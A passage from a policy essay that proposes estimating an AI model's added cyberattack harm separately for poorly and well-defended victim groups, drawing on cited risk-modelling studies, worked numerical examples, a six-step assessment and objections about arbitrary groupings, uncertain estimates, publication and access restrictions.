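The same model does more harm if more attackers can use it. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the added harm by a factor for each release condition, with unrestricted online access set at 1. Applying their factors to two rows of the previous table gives these results:

| Who has access | Factor, small firms | Added harm, small firms | Factor, hardened organisations | Added harm, hardened organisations |
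|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $16.5 billion | 2 | $125 million |
| Anyone, online | 1 | $8.25 billion | 1 | $63 million |
| Anyone, online, with safety filters | 0.58 | $4.8 billion | 0.50 | $31 million |
| Vetted users only | 0.005 | $41 million | 0.045 | $3 million |

Vetting is estimated to cut the added harm to small firms by 99.5% and to hardened organisations by 95.5%. The paper assumes that unskilled criminals seldom pass identity checks, while sophisticated attackers can get in through front companies or stolen accounts. If so, vetting protects weaker victims most, even if the developer introduced it to protect banks. But nobody has measured these reductions, and the paper describes them as targets for an audit to check.

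### Small firms and large firms

The calculation builds on work by the nonprofit SaferAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine attack scenarios, including two pairs that differ mainly in the size of the victim. In one pair, a ransomware gang of about ten people with $1 million attacks either a small firm with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million, or a large firm with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion.

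The researchers looked for signs that AI would let gangs move up to bigger, better-defended victims. They found no clear evidence of this for ransomware. As AI improved, successful attacks rose sharply on small firms but only modestly on large ones. The results for power companies were mixed, because more attackers went after large companies but successful attacks increased less there than at small ones.

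These results come from expert judgement, not from observed attacks. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in the small-firm scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. Where both groups answered, the humans expected much larger increases in harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. Comparing small and large firms is therefore fair only if the same kind of expert rated both.

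Even the small firm is much better protected than a clinic with nobody monitoring its network. Murray and colleagues assume that the firm "generally implements the cybersecurity fundamentals well". It is also rich enough that a gang could hope for a ransom of about $100,000.

### An example with two groups

To extend the calculation to groups of victims, an evaluator would estimate the number of attempts, the success rate and the losses for each group, with and without the model. The figures below are invented, and the number of attempts is the same with and without the model.

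| | Hardened group | Weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.1% | 2% |
| Success rate with the model | 0.2% | 6% |
| Extra successes | 1 | 4,000 |
| Loss per success | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Added harm | $50 million | $200 million |

The model adds $250 million of harm in total. A developer that tested it only on well-defended targets would find $50 million of that harm, or one fifth.

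Suppose instead that each success against the hardened group costs the victim $500 million. The added harm to that group is then $500 million, and the weak group's share of the total falls from 80% to 29%. The hardened group suffers more of the added harm whenever a hardened victim's loss exceeds $200 million. A developer that concentrates on hardened targets may therefore be focusing on the larger part of the harm, but it needs an estimate for both groups to know.

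The number of attempts matters just as much. If the model made attacks so cheap that criminals doubled their attempts on the weak group, the added harm to that group would rise from $200 million to $500 million.

Despite the reversal, the model still leads to 4,000 extra break-ins in the weak group and one in the hardened group. Whether 4,000 small losses matter more than one large loss of the same total value is a moral question. Applying distributional weights means choosing one particular answer.

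### Six steps

A differential-vulnerability assessment estimates harm separately for groups of victims who differ in vulnerability. For a cyber model, it could work as follows:

1. **Choose the groups.** The evaluator divides possible victims by things that affect how much they would suffer, such as how quickly they install patches, whether anyone monitors their networks, and whether they could afford to rebuild.
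2. **Set a target baseline for each group.** The evaluator describes a typical member, including its software, its oldest missing patch and who would notice an alarm.
3. **Test the model against each baseline.** The attackers' skill, tools and time stay the same, so that only the victim changes. Some attackers work without the model, for comparison.
4. **Estimate harm and recovery.** The evaluator combines the test results with estimates of attempts and losses, and estimates how long victims would be out of action and how many would never reopen.
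5. **Report each group.** The report gives a range for each group's added harm, along with the number of victims.
6. **Decide the response.** The developer or regulator decides what to do about each result.

Testing weak targets can take fewer attempts than testing strong ones. In the two-group example, testers would need roughly 23,500 attempts with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the strong group's rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. For the weak group's rise from 2% to 6%, they would need only about 370 of each.

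The fourth step has to account for harm that spreads from one group to another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that cyberattacks can cascade across connected systems. Suppose one in every 4,000 break-ins at weak organisations gives the attacker a way into one of their hardened customers, causing $50 million of harm. The 4,000 extra break-ins would then cause another $50 million of harm, as much as the model adds through direct attacks on the hardened group.

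Evaluators already carry out parts of this process:

| Step | Who already does something similar |
|---|---|
| Choose the groups | Murray and colleagues, by size of firm; Kempermann and colleagues, by chatbot users' circumstances |
| Set a baseline for each | Murray and colleagues; AISI, for each of its simulated networks |
| Test | AISI, on networks with different levels of protection; Kempermann and colleagues, with invented users |
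| Estimate harm and recovery | Murray and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues, in dollars only |
| Report each group | Kempermann and colleagues; OpenAI, for tests about users in distress |
| Decide the response | OpenAI and Google, though their cyber thresholds don't require results for each group |

The largest gap is in measuring recovery, since a dollar figure for lost records doesn't show whether a clinic was closed for two days or two months. AISI could fairly easily add the reporting step to its cyber work because it already has networks of very different strength. It would need to keep running the weak ones and publish their results alongside those from the stronger ones.

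### What the argument needs

Showing that groups differ as much as they do in the example isn't enough to justify assessing them separately. The argument also needs five premises:

1. A developer can respond sensibly to a bad result for the weak group.
2. Evaluators can choose groups that aren't arbitrary.
3. Their estimates are good enough to be useful.
4. Publishing the results does more good than harm.
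5. The response leaves the weak group safer.

Each of them is open to a serious objection.

### Nearly every model would cross the threshold

Existing tools can already break into neglected networks, so if a bad result for the weakly defended group blocked a model's release, developers might have to withhold almost every model.

Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never finished The Last Ones would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it. That is about 50 times their $1 billion reference point, which they borrow from state law. However, they assume that the model would help with phishing, simple malware and small-firm ransomware as much as Mythos Preview does, so their calculation doesn't show that every weaker model would add so much.

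The objection is right about a ban on release. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting harm to each group without making every result a bar to release. For example:

| Finding | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Little added harm to either group | Publish the results |
| Much added harm to the weak group, but not on a catastrophic scale | Publish, warn bodies that support the group, and monitor accounts for attacks on many targets at once |
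| Much added harm to the hardened group, or a catastrophic total | Hold back the model until safeguards reduce the harm |

Estimating harm separately for each group keeps the strictest measures for severe harm, as developers want, but counts the weak group's losses towards the total. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, already has a somewhat similar threshold. Jackson and colleagues record that it covers automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", but only if the attacks could cause critical damage.

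Developers might publish bad results and do nothing about them. A regulator could require them to respond in writing to the worst result for any group, even if only to say that no safeguard would help. This duty would be modest, but clinics would at least know that they had to find protection elsewhere.

### The groups are arbitrary

The choice of groups can change the result. In the example, the weak group's success rate rises from 2% to 6%, but this could be an average of two different halves. The rate might rise from 1% to 9% for organisations with old software and stay at 3% for those with default passwords. All $200 million of added harm would then fall on the organisations with old software, and an evaluator who reported only the average would hide this.

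A developer could also avoid a limit by dividing victims into smaller groups. If a rule applied to any group with more than $100 million of added harm, the developer could split a weakly defended group with $200 million of added harm into ten groups with $20 million each, and the rule would apply to none of them.

It would help if the evaluator fixed the groups before testing, chose them by features known to affect harm, and always published the total across groups. It could then repeat the calculation with the victims grouped differently to see whether the conclusion changes. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers, governments and outside organisations set thresholds together, and the same parties could also choose the victim groups together. People who run clinics would probably know better than a developer which differences between clinics matter.

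Size is a convenient way to divide companies, and it partly reflects how well they are defended. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that 34% of medium-sized companies use a second login check, compared with 87% of large ones. But a large company can still be poorly defended, for example if it has a neglected supplier website, so grouping victims by their actual defences would be better where the data exists.

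The choice of groups will still be somewhat arbitrary, but so is current practice, because a developer that tests only hardened networks has also chosen a group. If the developer names the group, critics can at least object to the choice.

### The estimates are poor

This is probably the most serious objection. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 10 gangs would each make 200 attempts a year in their small-firm scenario without AI, or 2,000 in total. Their low estimates are 1 gang and 75 attempts, and their high estimates are 40 gangs and 500 attempts each. Multiplying the extremes gives a range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year.

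Estimates of an attack's chance of success are no better. For an attack on a larger company, Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% by multiplying the chances of the separate steps and 60% from AISI's test. They acknowledge the sevenfold difference but don't resolve it. Experts can also make simple mistakes. One of the nine in the SaferAI study seems to have ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate for AI-assisted attacks that was only a third of it.

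But a rough estimate is sometimes enough to compare the groups' harm. Suppose the estimate of 100,000 attempts on the weak group in the two-group example could be off by up to a factor of four in either direction. The weak group's added harm would then be between $50 million and $800 million. If the hardened group's added harm is $50 million, the weak group's is at least as large. If the hardened group's is $500 million, either group's could be larger, so an evaluator could not honestly rank them.

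This is close to how the SaferAI researchers want people to use their work. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures but think the figures can help with comparisons and priorities.

Another argument for publishing uncertain numbers is that others can correct them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that vague words such as "significantly" are hard to prove wrong. If evaluators predict that damage will rise tenfold and losses hardly change, anyone can see that the estimate needs revising. Jackson and colleagues also want developers to update thresholds as new evidence arrives.

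Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with margins of safety. This is reasonable for precautions such as monitoring accounts, but less convincing for measures with serious downsides, such as withholding a model, where a sevenfold error could lead to the wrong decision.

### Publication could guide attackers

A report that compares groups of victims could help criminals choose between them. Figures on recovery would be especially useful to extortionists. If a report showed that a certain kind of clinic usually closes after five days offline, they would know which clinics to threaten and how long to wait.

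Attackers already know a good deal about who is weakly defended, though. They can learn more from an internet scan, like the one that found more than 600 weak firewalls, than from any table of average success rates. AISI has published results from undefended networks since at least April 2026 without giving criminals a list of real targets.

The evaluator can publish the size of the harm to each group and withhold details that would help someone cause it, such as the names of products, the flaws the model used and the instructions that worked. Regulators and organisations that help each group defend itself could receive the full report, including the recovery times. Withholding details from the public makes it harder for outsiders to check the work, which is also a problem with Anthropic's reports on software flaws. An independent auditor with full access could only partly solve this problem.

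Nobody can say with much confidence how much publication would change attackers' choices, which is a good reason to publish broad ranges first and add detail only where defenders need it.

### Restrictions could deprive small defenders of help

A model that helps an attacker find flaws can also help a clinic find them. If the developer responds to a bad result by limiting access to vetted users, the identity check may exclude the clinic's volunteer as well as a criminal.

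Anterola and colleagues can't determine whether the benefit outweighs the harm, because they set the value of AI to defenders at zero. As a check, they calculate that total harm would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion if defensive AI prevented up to 75% of the added harm from less skilled attackers. They think defensive AI is most mature against phishing and simple malware, partly because the largest technology companies already use it. A clinic that gets its email from one of those companies may benefit without doing anything, but it gets no such help with an old server it runs itself.

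In the two-group example, attackers succeed against 6% of weak targets when access to the model is open. Suppose that restricting access would lower this to 3%, but would also stop weak organisations from getting any help from the model. Suppose also that, with open access, some of them would use the model to fix their systems, and that attacks on those organisations would then always fail. Open access would be better for the group only if more than half of its members fixed their systems this way. That seems unlikely for organisations that take a year to install a patch.

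But if criminals could switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good, the restriction might lower their success rate only to 5%. Open access would then be better if just over a sixth of the group used the model to protect itself. Both calculations assume that attackers wouldn't redirect their attempts from organisations that had protected themselves to those that hadn't. If they did, the unprotected organisations would be in more danger.

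The developer can also take a middle course, letting anyone use the model to check settings and install updates but providing working exploits only to vetted users, including security companies that look after many clinics. An assessment that included defenders' gains in each group would show whether these measures were enough.
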